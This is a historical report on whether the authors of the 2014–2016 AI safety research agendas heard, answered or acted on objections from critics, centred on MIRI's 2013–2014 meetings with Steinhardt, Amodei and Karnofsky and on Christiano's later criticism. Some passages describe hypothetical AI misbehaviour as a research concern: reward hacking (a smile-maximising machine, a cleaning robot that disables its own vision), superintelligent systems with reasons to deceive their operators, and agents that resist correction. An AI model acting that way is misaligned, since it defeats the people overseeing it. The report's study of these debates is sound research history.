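# Did the authors of the 2014–2016 AI safety agendas engage with their critics?

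## The agendas, their critics and what counts as engagement

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially harm that a system's builders did not intend. Its first research agendas date from 2014 to 2016. In this report, an agenda is a document from those years that sets out which AI safety problems its authors think people should work on, and why. An agenda author is someone who wrote one or directed the organisation that issued it. Machine-learning researchers, economists, a funder, and fairness researchers, who study discrimination and unequal error rates in automated decisions about people, raised objections at the time. Transcripts, reviews, reference lists and court exhibits show, at least in part, whether those objections reached the agenda authors, how they answered, and whether any plan changed. These findings do not depend on who later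 proved right about AI.

Four organisations matter most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed its work in 2016, MIRI spent several years mainly explaining the problems of AI safety to others, then changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, in 2005, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. FHI gives 16 April 2024 as its closing date. Google Brain was one of Google's AI research groups until Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023 (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023).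 OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from its funders, according to its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015).

### Four agendas and two texts that worked like agendas

MIRI's first agenda is the most mathematical of the four. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that testing cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers, since it may find plans that never came up in the tests, and that its designers also need a formal account of why it will behave well. They compare this to computer chess. No chess program searches the whole tree of possible games, but until Claude Shannon described chess in terms of trees and backtracking, nobody could say what a good shortcut was meant to approximate.

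Four of their six topics concern the reliability of a reasoning agent:

- how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself;
- how it should evaluate actions that it will not in fact take (decision theory);
- how it should reason about logical claims that it lacks the computing power to settle (logical uncertainty);
- how it can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself (Vingean reflection).

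The fifth topic is corrigibility, the design of agents that do not resist correction or shutdown. The sixth is value learning, in which a system infers what people want from data because nobody can write it all down. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately picked subjects that few others were studying, so they left out program verification, although they called it crucial. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) dates the release to 23 December 2014. A note that MIRI added in July 2016 gives the title that the usual name, the Agent Foundations agenda, comes from.

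The Research Priorities document covers far more ground. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, issued it in January 2015 with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit of which Tegmark was president. The text cited here, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016), is the version *AI Magazine* published later in 2015, by which time the letter had over 8,000 signatures. The short-term half covers unemployment, inequality, liability, autonomous weapons and privacy, then four problems for computer science: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security and human control. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible fails on validity if it dumps its container and cleans up the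 same dirt again. The long-term half covers the same four problems for systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. To readers who think such systems unlikely, Russell and colleagues reply that a non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a non-negligible probability of fire is enough to justify home insurance.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. The six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, write about accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. They illustrate five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It has to treat stray phones and candy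 wrappers differently without asking a human each time (scalable oversight). It should not learn about electricity by putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration), and habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift). The authors say that they support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that they are discussing something else.

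MIRI's machine-learning agenda asks what would follow if techniques like those of 2016 led all the way to general AI. MIRI (2016) announced it on 4 May and assigned half of its research team to it. The full version, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, followed on 27 July. Three of its eight topics keep people involved in a system's decisions: detecting when training data leave a case ambiguous, imitating humans, and helping an overseer judge what the system has done. The other five concern systems that act with less supervision, and include measures of impact, "mild" optimisation that stops at good enough, and concepts that steer clear of odd edge cases. (Asked for burritos, the machine should not make extremely small ones because they are cheaper.)

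The machine-learning agenda overlaps considerably with *Concrete Problems*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the agendas differ in where they start: Agent Foundations with the least understood long-term problems, *Concrete Problems* with the long-term problems most applicable to present systems, and the machine-learning agenda somewhere in between.

Two other texts served as agendas, though neither has the form of one. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the reasoning behind the other agendas. Soares and Fallenstein cite individual chapters for the claim that most goals would give a superintelligent system reasons to deceive its operators, and for the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves in a feedback loop. OpenAI's announcement of 11 December 2015 is a plan for an institution and doesn't list research problems. It describes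 a leading laboratory without shareholders that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

### The critics

- Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then young researchers at Stanford, thought that MIRI underrated statistical methods and worried about implausible failures.
- Paul Christiano favoured prosaic alignment, his term for aligning advanced AI built by scaling up known machine-learning methods, without new insight into intelligence.
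- Open Philanthropy judged that the Agent Foundations agenda had made limited progress and had limited potential to reduce risk.
- Many AI researchers doubted that superintelligence was close enough, or an intelligence explosion likely enough, to deserve their attention.
- The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan disputed steps in the argument for catastrophe. Hanson's main target was fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI too quick for others to catch up or respond.
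- Labour-market researchers such as Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Osborne studied a different danger, the effect of automation on jobs and incomes.
- Fairness researchers pointed to harm that automated decisions were already doing to people.
- Opponents of OpenAI's openness, rivals among them, thought it dangerous to hand powerful AI to everyone.

Some people who criticised one agenda also helped write another, and so had to answer critics themselves. Steinhardt and Amodei argued with MIRI in 2013. In 2016 they and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and all three were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI.

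### Five outcomes

To illustrate all the outcomes, suppose an engineer, Vale, writes a safety agenda for delivery drones that covers only navigation errors. A chemist, Berg, objects that battery fires will hurt more people.

- *Heard*: a record shows that an agenda author read or listened to the objection. The minutes of a workshop place Vale in the audience for Berg's talk.
- *Answered*: an agenda author gave reasons in reply, in public or in a document since released. Vale writes on her website that batteries already have safety standards and navigation software has none. "I disagree" would not be enough.
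- *Acted on*: an agenda, plan or decision changed, and the record ties the change to the objection. Vale's second edition has a chapter on batteries, and its preface credits Berg. Without the preface, or some other link to Berg, the cause of the change would stay open.
- *Set aside by scope*: the agenda names the concern as important and declares it outside the document's subject. Vale's introduction calls battery fires a serious matter and restricts the agenda to navigation.
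- *No record of contact*: no evidence has turned up that the objection reached an agenda author. Berg published in a chemistry journal, and nothing that Vale wrote mentions it. She may have read it all the same.

An exchange can have more than one of these outcomes. If an author answers an objection but does not act on it, that is not a sign of bad faith, since some objections deserve rejection. Setting a concern aside as out of scope is harder to judge, because an author can do that without having read any critics. It comes closer to an answer when the author explains the choice of scope.

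### What the evidence can show

A citation proves that the authors knew a work existed, but not that they understood its objection, and authors often cite a critic for something other than the criticism. Soares and Fallenstein cite Christiano for a proposed method of working out what a person would want on reflection, which is unrelated to any dispute over MIRI's priorities. Amodei and colleagues cite "some critics" of speculative talk about superintelligence to agree with them.

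Acknowledgements are evidence that people were in contact, but poor evidence of what they discussed. In its May 2016 announcement, MIRI thanks Christiano for seeding ideas, and Chris Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for "valuable discussion". Russell and colleagues thank Brynjolfsson and Osborne for feedback. A reader can't tell from either acknowledgement what the advice was or whether any of it was critical.

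A public reply is the best evidence that an author answered a critic, but it still needs to be compared with the original objection, because people often answer a weaker version. A reply may also not name the critic. Soares and Fallenstein respond to what "some think" about their choice of topics, so they had either met the complaint or foreseen it, but readers can't tell who, if anyone, had made it.

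Meeting transcripts establish who attended but are less reliable for exact words. MIRI edited and paraphrased its transcript of the 2013 meeting with Steinhardt and Amodei, partly to protect privacy. Steinhardt drafted the accompanying summary of disagreements, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote his own side of it. A couple of points were left out because the participants could not agree on the phrasing. The transcript and summary represent the participants' positions well, but not the tone of their conversation.

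Private emails, such as those of OpenAI's founders that came out as court exhibits, can show reasons that the writers never gave in public, and they date from the time of the decision. But the parties to a lawsuit choose exhibits that help their case, so a topic missing from the released emails may have been discussed in emails that weren't filed.

Later recollections rank lowest. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns that his oral history of FHI will be neither unbiased nor complete. Such a memoir is useful for finding documents and for learning about events that left none. It cannot by itself establish what somebody thought ten years earlier, because the writer knows how things turned out.

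The agendas themselves need checking too, because web pages change. The copy of the founding announcement now on OpenAI's site expresses the belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the text on the day of its release, with the sentence ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words a day later. The word "safely" matters a good deal to the dispute over whether the founders had thought about the dangers of openness.

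A missing citation is weak evidence that a text went unread. People read much more than they cite, and they cite mainly what they use. A good part of this argument also took place in conversation, which doesn't appear in a reference list unless someone chooses to mention it. Taylor and colleagues say that talks with Christiano inspired some of their topics, which would otherwise be hard to detect. An omission is slightly stronger evidence in *Concrete Problems*, which surveys some 170 papers, than in OpenAI's announcement, which has no reference list.

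### The order of events

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the 2016 problems against real uses of AI and finds dimensions that existing frameworks do not adequately address. This may be a sound criticism of the agenda, but because it came eight years later, it is not evidence of how Amodei and colleagues treated their critics in 2016.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
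| 2009 | A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reports overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion | Objection |
| 2013 | Carl Frey and Michael Osborne publish a study of which jobs computers could take over | Rival concern |
| 27 October 2013 | Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell debate with MIRI; the transcript appears on 13 January 2014 | Objection |
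| 2014 | Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee publish *The Second Machine Age*, on technology and work | Rival concern |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Text that worked like an agenda |
| 23 December 2014 | MIRI releases the Agent Foundations agenda | Agenda |
| January 2015 | The Research Priorities document accompanies the open letter | Agenda |
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI announces its founding | Text that worked like an agenda |
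| 4 May 2016 | MIRI announces its machine-learning agenda | Agenda |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems* appears | Agenda |
| 27 July 2016 | MIRI releases the full machine-learning agenda | Agenda |
| Later in 2016 | Open Philanthropy publishes its review of MIRI | Objection |
| January 2024 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* appears | Objection, after the fact |

Critics may have raised objections privately before publishing them, so publication dates show only the latest that an objection could have arrived. Open Philanthropy's review appeared too late to influence any of the four agendas, but its staff had been talking informally with MIRI for years, and MIRI may have heard the same doubts long before anyone wrote them up.

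## MIRI and its machine-learning critics, 2013–2015

On 27 October 2013, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell and later head of Open Philanthropy, met MIRI to argue about its strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there, joined him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow, and Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, spoke for MIRI. The visitors were friendly critics, whom MIRI described as fellow members of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

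Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Steinhardt and Amodei often told each other that MIRI was following a bad strategy, but that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. According to MIRI's transcript, he suggested that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explain their work first and the visitors then react.

Yudkowsky said that nobody else was dealing with Friendly AI, his name for AI that reliably acts in people's interests, so MIRI would gather people who could do the theory and find the money to pay them. He had little hope of making a careless project safe by handing it a set of results thirty years later, because he thought a project would have to build safety in from the start.

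Steinhardt immediately raised three objections. He did not agree that AI researchers recognised reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also thought developers could add safety later than MIRI supposed, if someone had already done enough technical work on it. Amodei asked why a vision module that nobody fully understands should make a whole AI dangerous. Yudkowsky conceded a good deal, saying that learned perception was basically fine, as was most machine learning at its then-current level of power. He worried about methods that choose actions, especially when those actions include modifying the system itself.

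The meeting produced 62 pages of edited transcript and a summary of twelve disagreements, each with a page number and a phrase to search for. Yudkowsky thought Steinhardt's draft put several of his views badly and sent back new wording. Steinhardt kept his own statements and Yudkowsky's went in mostly unchanged, without the two seeking a text both could accept. Muehlhauser put the result in a shared document and asked the others about unclear points, and MIRI published it once all five were happy. Readers therefore have the objections in Steinhardt's words and the answers in Yudkowsky's, which is unusual for a private argument. MIRI clearly heard these critics and answered them, but it is less clear how good the answers were and whether MIRI's plans changed.

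### What a thousand trials can guarantee

Steinhardt had the impression that Yudkowsky distrusted statistical guarantees altogether. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted a guarantee to hold as stated. His example was a barrel whose contents are independent and identically distributed, meaning every draw comes from the same unchanging mix and no draw affects the next. After 1,000 trials, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure.

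He evidently meant 1,000 trials without a failure. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then puts the chance that the next trial fails at

(0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 1/1,002,

just under Yudkowsky's figure. A more cautious statistician would claim less. If 0.3% of the items in the barrel were bad, a clean run of 1,000 would still happen about one time in twenty, so at 95% confidence the trials rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Either way, the person who ran the trials knows a lot about that barrel.

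Now suppose somebody swaps the barrel before the next draw. The formula still gives 1/1,002, but the real chance of failure could be anything from 0 to 1. Even if only one draw in fifty comes from a second barrel in which everything is bad, the failure rate is at least 2%, about twenty times what the formula gave.

A policy that has worked 10,000 times in simulation and then runs once in the real world has undergone what Yudkowsky called a context change. He expected superintelligence to bring an especially large one, because a system that rewrites its own code risks a critical failure with each rewrite, and because a superintelligent system would alter conditions that nothing before it had been able to alter. He doubted that statistical testing could give anyone even 90% confidence in such a system, and he thought anyone who really had 90% could reach 99.99999% with a little more effort.

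Steinhardt did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that the world changes all the time, long before superintelligence. Web addresses change, for instance, and a system that can't cope with such changes will never become powerful enough to be dangerous. He agreed that the change would be larger at superintelligence, but asked why it would be a fundamentally different problem. Yudkowsky answered that the problems are similar at a deep enough level, "which is why there's any hope whatsoever". But he expected a fast takeoff, rather than a series of gradually worse AI disasters from which people could learn.

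Much of the dispute depends on that expectation. If AI improves slowly, each change of context is small and engineers can test again after it, as Steinhardt wanted, but if it improves very fast, they may not get a second test. Neither man offered much evidence about how fast AI would improve.

Amodei tried to sum up the rest as a choice between formal proof and statistics, with Yudkowsky on the side of proof. Yudkowsky did not fully accept that description. He thought the logic used in theorem-proving programs was poorly suited to the outside world, which a system has to reason about with probabilities. He wanted proofs about the reasoning itself, especially at the point where a system modifies itself, so that errors would not accumulate with each modification. His entry in the summary accordingly calls for "lawful probabilistic reasoning" and a transparent utility function, the formula by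 which a system ranks outcomes. According to Steinhardt's entry, statistical approaches can be very robust without strong assumptions, and logical ones are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Both men wanted the system to use probability, but they disagreed about how much anyone could, or had to, prove.

### The machine that maximises smiles

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was an AI that pursues smiling faces. While it is weak, it can get them only by making people happy, and its programmers see nothing wrong. Once it can make smiling faces directly, it covers the universe with them.

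Steinhardt thought this machine would be extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei thought it had a brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that its model clearly distinguished smiles from happiness, and that it had achieved its goal both before and after the change. In his view, the programmers had misunderstood the machine, because they had never known what its goal was, only that it had produced happiness the last 10,000 times.

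Amodei went on to argue that to make people smile at all, the machine needs a detailed model of what makes them smile, which in ordinary life is what makes them happy. It seemed weird to him that programmers would build something with such a rich picture of people and give it such a crude goal. He also suggested that safety and competence might go together, so that a large share of the AIs capable of ending the world would first make some disabling mistake about how the world works. Yudkowsky accepted the correlation but said that, although an AI has to work in order to be safe, it can work without being safe.

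He based this on a difference between beliefs and values. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will make bad predictions, and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. If something changes 10% of its utility function, the AI can't use the other 90% to detect that the 10% is wrong, because on values "reality doesn't bite back". An AI would also learn to predict what people approve of, but only as a fact about them, and the things that win approval include every method of fooling them. Karnofsky asked whether there was really no natural difference between superficial approval and what a reasonable person would call flourishing. Yudkowsky answered that a machine has no practical reason to work out that difference unless it already cares about it.

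Steinhardt granted much of this. He called the problem of giving an AI the right values "pretty real", and argued that nobody can work out what to value from information about the world alone, so a learning system gets no supervision on values unless somebody ties them to something that produces feedback. But he was more hopeful about who would solve it. People would want machines to pursue goals too complicated to write out by hand, and researchers were already working on programs that watch an expert drive and infer what the driver wants (smooth road is good, slippery road is less good, and leaving the road is very bad). Yudkowsky had not heard of this as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He asked whether the program had come up with the idea of slipperiness by itself, and it had not, because its designers had classified the road in advance. Yudkowsky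 agreed that companies had a reason to build programs that form such ideas themselves, and thought they might well succeed. But he expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction, and doubted that it would progress smoothly from there to superintelligence.

A reader of the summary alone learns that Steinhardt and Amodei found this class of failure implausible, but not how much Steinhardt had conceded. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about brittle models, since an accurate picture of people doesn't give a machine a reason to care about them. He was less convincing on whether competent engineers would end up with such a goal. His answer assumes they could not look inside the system and see what it was pursuing, which the participants also disputed. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an oracle AI, one that only answers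 questions, while Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later.

### Whether academics need more than plain English

Steinhardt and Amodei thought that MIRI could describe a problem to academics in English and leave the rest to them, since academics learn how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky said that he treasured such miracles but did not intend to rely on them. He thought MIRI would have to "crispify" a problem until it was half or four-fifths solved before passing it to anyone else.

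This difference reflected a deeper disagreement about academics. Yudkowsky had noticed that novices with ideas about Friendly AI never seemed to ask what could go wrong with those ideas. Steinhardt and Karnofsky thought this irrelevant to academics, because people in better-developed fields do not behave that way and because attacking one's own ideas is only one of several research skills. Karnofsky believed that academics mainly lacked the willingness to choose a subject purely by how much good the work would do, and that they would still make good researchers if somebody got them interested. Yudkowsky thought many things were going wrong in academia at once.

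MIRI could easily have tested who was right by writing up a handful of problems in English, sending them to a few departments and counting the useful replies. The summary mentions no such plan. Three months later, though, Muehlhauser reported on MIRI's own workshops.

### A second meeting, with more agreement

MIRI kept talking to its critics. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky held another long discussion with Karnofsky on 16 January 2014, and MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* lists three earlier ones. On 21 January, eight days after the October transcript came out, Muehlhauser met Steinhardt without the others. According to MIRI, they discussed communication style, inferential distance (how much background a listener lacks), research directions and Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty that can't be given a probability).

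According to a transcript MIRI published (2014), the workshops had taught Muehlhauser that motive mattered. People who treated a problem as an interesting logic puzzle, without asking how an AI would use the answer, could work all day on something very close to MIRI's subject and produce nothing of value for Friendly AI. This partly supports Yudkowsky. But it comes from the people who ran the workshops, and it suggests that researchers need to know what a problem is for, which they could learn from a page of plain English.

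Steinhardt advised MIRI to change its pitch. He would begin with the harm that badly engineered systems do, add that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and conclude that somebody has to prevent unacceptable software errors. Nobody would first need to accept MIRI's more unusual views about self-improving AI. Steinhardt did not accept all of them himself, but he still thought the problem was really important. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs".

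More surprisingly, they also agreed about part of the research. Muehlhauser was not sure, but thought program synthesis (automatically writing programs that meet a specification) might be even more likely to help than MIRI's work on decision theory. Steinhardt shared this intuition. He said he could not tell MIRI how to persuade AI researchers that decision theory was relevant, because he thought it was unlikely to be relevant.

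Steinhardt most wanted work on formal specification. Computer scientists can often prove that a program meets a formal requirement, but writing a requirement that captures what people intuitively want is much harder, and few people were trying. He also recommended better tools for interpreting what a system has learned, and verification methods that combine logic with probability.

He wanted researchers to start with present systems and gradually work up to more complex ones, though he warned that work on the easy problems might be entirely different in character from work on the hard ones. Muehlhauser expected this difference to be common. He said the makers of a self-improving AI can't just test it, turn it off, tweak it and test it again, because it is too capable. Still, he could imagine a small verified core making the decisions while unverified components handled vision and movement.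 Engineers had done something comparable when they formally verified seL4, the small central part of an operating system.

Muehlhauser saw one drawback in the new pitch, which was that it might not lead researchers to the topics Yudkowsky thought useful. Muehlhauser himself had hopes for a wider range of work. As MIRI's executive director, he thus agreed with a critic about the presentation and leaned towards him on the relative value of decision theory. Eleven months later, MIRI published an agenda that followed neither view.

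### What happened to the objections in the agenda

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, who wrote the Agent Foundations agenda, had attended neither meeting. They side with Yudkowsky on testing, for a reason close to his point about context change. Their comparison with computer chess also works as a reply to the complaint that logical methods won't scale, since they treat the theory as something for practical programs to approximate. This answers Steinhardt's objection in substance, but leaves open whether a practical approximation exists for the problems MIRI chose.

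Decision theory and reflection both stayed in the agenda. Judging by its table of contents, the version with the later title, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has about five pages on designing reliable agents, one on agents that tolerate errors and two on specifying values. The five pages cover decision theory, reflection, logical uncertainty and realistic world-models. Steinhardt had told MIRI that decision theory was unlikely to be relevant, had denied that reflection was a well-acknowledged problem, and was not sure that his preferred kind of verification needed a theory of logical uncertainty.

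The agenda's general defence of its topics is that few others were working on them. That is a reasonable way for a small institute to choose, but it doesn't answer Steinhardt's objection that decision theory would not help, since a topic can be both neglected and unhelpful.

Soares and Fallenstein applied the same policy to his main proposal, leaving out program verification because others were studying it. Muehlhauser had said in January that program analysis and synthesis already received far more investment than Friendly AI. But Steinhardt had argued that researchers had neglected the specification half of the problem. Value learning, one of the agenda's six topics, partly addresses specification, since people may not have to write down everything they want if a system can learn it.

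MIRI did not adopt the new pitch either. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces an introduction that begins with intelligence as the source of human power and moves directly to superintelligence. The opening does not mention badly engineered software. The announcement also describes the paper as mainly for a technical audience, including AI scientists. This fits Steinhardt's advice to show researchers a clearly identified next problem, but it fits Yudkowsky's plan to "crispify" problems just as well. Yudkowsky had told the October meeting that he needed to write up a list of open problems as fast as possible. The technical format is therefore not evidence that MIRI had taken Steinhardt's advice.

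The agenda's main topics are also older than the criticism. In October 2013 Paul Christiano was developing probabilistic metamathematics, a way to assign probabilities to logical statements, which had come out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012. In January 2014 Muehlhauser listed "principled reflective reasoning" and "indirect normativity", in which an AI works out what is valuable instead of following a list, among the areas MIRI might specialise in. These are closely related to the agenda's work on logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection and value learning. MIRI answered several of the objections and kept its research direction. Its machine-learning agenda of 2016 came closer to Steinhardt's sliding scale, and MIRI thanked him for discussion, but no published document links that change to these two meetings.

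### Two statements of position in 2015

Steinhardt set out his own view in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015). He asks whether AI deserves the same engineering care as a bridge, and whether it deserves more. He answers yes to the first question, even in the short term, because machine learning does not yet meet ordinary engineering standards. Its models are opaque, hard to divide into parts, poorly understood, and fragile when conditions change. As a measured example of the barrel problem, he cites a program for recognising names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same.

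He tentatively agrees that extra care is needed. He lists the risks of cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment, opaque systems in positions of power, and "mis-optimization", in which a highly capable AI pursues an overly narrow goal and harms people in the process. He thinks each is unlikely but not implausible, and that together they might pose a large risk. He also accepts that an AI's abilities may change too quickly for trial and error, as Muehlhauser had argued in January 2014.

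He writes that he does not necessarily endorse MIRI's agenda or the Research Priorities document, but considers both a big step in the right direction. He would like each group to justify its choice of problems, so that the best arguments and counterarguments "rise to the top". His own list of research includes value learning, formal specification and transparency, but not decision theory. Soares, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Christiano all commented on a draft.

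By then Muehlhauser had left for a research post at GiveWell. Soares replaced him as MIRI's director on 1 June 2015, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. (Muehlhauser continued to discuss specification with Steinhardt. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) lists Muehlhauser as a research analyst and Steinhardt as a science advisor at Open Philanthropy.) Soares then explained the thinking behind MIRI's research in "MIRI's Approach", which MIRI (2015) published on 27 July. He does not mention Steinhardt or the two meetings, but he answers the kind of objection raised there and by Steinhardt.

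He considers testing essential but not sufficient, a softer position than Yudkowsky's had sounded. His evidence is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects designs, to produce a circuit that oscillates. One solution did without the capacitors a human designer would use. It used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested it on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant, they would never have seen the problem, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio.

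The genetic algorithm is better evidence than the smiling faces because it is a real case. The search met its target in a way that its designers had not imagined, and its solution would have failed in a room without a computer. But the example does not settle the argument with Amodei, who had doubted that a system with a detailed understanding of people would go wrong in that way. The genetic algorithm had no information about people or what they wanted.

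Soares also explains that MIRI did not start from present systems because it was looking for problems that nobody could solve even if the task were far simpler. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. If the goal were instead to get a high score from an indestructible box, researchers would know in principle how to program it. The computer would try every possible hypothesis about the box, keep those that fit the evidence, and choose the actions those hypotheses predict will score best. It would never have to look inside a hypothesis. To make diamond, it has to look inside its model of the world to find the carbon atoms, and still find them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. Nobody could write that program, even with unlimited computing power. Soares concludes that a basic concept is missing and that theory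 is the way to find it.

The example shows a gap in understanding, but it is a weaker argument that theorists must fill that gap before practitioners can. Soares himself acknowledges that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal grasp of probability theory.

When Soares posted *MIRI's Approach* (2015) on the forum LessWrong under the username So8res, Kaj Sotala commented that assuming limitless computing power might draw attention to the wrong problems. Sotala argued that a real system has to switch between rough and detailed models as it needs them, so it has no single true model in which to look for carbon. This changes the diamond puzzle, and he expected ordinary machine-learning work to solve the new version. Steinhardt's only contribution to the thread was a "+1" to that comment, and Soares did not reply to it. The "Jacob" Soares did answer was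 jacob_cannell, not Steinhardt, though he made a similar case for approximate methods and experiment. Soares told him that he would "readily accept" a solution that leaned heavily on statistical modelling, and would be astonished by one that avoided it. This was close to what Steinhardt had been asking for in 2013, but Soares still wanted to understand in principle why such a solution would work.

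### Whether the critics learned from MIRI

In 2013 Steinhardt and Amodei found the smiling-face type of failure implausible. In June 2016 they and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems*, which lists "avoiding reward hacking" as a practical research problem. The smiling-face machine is an extreme case of reward hacking, because it scores well in a way its designers did not intend. MIRI may have changed their minds, but this sequence alone does not show that it did.

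There is some evidence that Steinhardt's conversation with Yudkowsky influenced him. In his 2015 essay, Steinhardt admits that mis-optimization may seem implausible, then defends the idea with an argument very close to Yudkowsky's: an AI with false beliefs will notice its wrong predictions, but it may never get evidence that it has learned the wrong values. However, he credits Bostrom for the problem of narrow goals, and Yudkowsky only for a separate argument about how easily an AI could gain power. Steinhardt had also stated much of the point about values in October 2013, after Yudkowsky raised it. The conversation probably sharpened a view he already partly held.

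Less evidence is available on Amodei. His 2013 objection was about an AI that understands people in detail but still pursues a crude goal. The office robot in *Concrete Problems* that disables its own vision doesn't need that understanding, so he could have written about it in 2016 without retracting anything he had said to Yudkowsky. Distributional shift, another of the paper's problems, resembles context change, but the accuracy figures in Steinhardt's essay come from a 2006 machine-learning paper, so the critics could have discovered the problem without MIRI.

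*Concrete Problems* also has a link to MIRI's critics. In January 2014, Steinhardt had urged MIRI to start from the harm done by poorly engineered systems, and *Concrete Problems* starts from accidents caused by poor design. Steinhardt was one of its six authors. Any of them might have chosen that opening, but it is very close to what he had proposed to MIRI.

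## Paul Christiano and MIRI

Paul Christiano, another of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, had worked on MIRI's mathematics before he criticised its priorities. According to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast on AI safety, he completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI. He therefore wrote his main criticisms of MIRI as a graduate student.

Christiano's collaboration with MIRI began with the workshop of November 2012. The following year he, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász drafted a paper on how a formal system can describe its own beliefs. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent and sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own notion of truth. Christiano and his co-authors used probability instead, and let the system know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly. The sentence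 "I give this sentence a probability below 50%" shows why the margin is needed. A system that gave it 40% would see that it was true and have to move to 100%, while one that gave it 60% would see that it was false and have to move to 0%. Only 50% is stable, because the system then can't tell whether its probability is below 50%.

Christiano also had ties to other agenda authors. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute gave him a grant for his writing on AI control, according to *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. He also advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI. MIRI's researchers knew his views, and in one case they wrote that they had changed their minds.

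### Whether AI could work out self-improvement for itself

MIRI wanted to know how an agent could modify itself and still pursue the same goal with very high probability. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes this difficult. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove an action is safe, and it is considering a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, it would try to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove this about itself. The agent can therefore approve only successors that use a weaker system of proof, and each later successor would need a weaker one still.

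In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano accepts that there are open questions about self-improvement but doubts that safety depends on answering them in advance. He imagines an agent, A, that shares human values and estimates any quantity as well as a person can. A is deciding whether to create another agent, B, so it estimates how good the world would be with B in it, as it would any other quantity. If A's judgment is as good as a person's, it won't predictably overrate or underrate B. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can probably leave it to such an AI.

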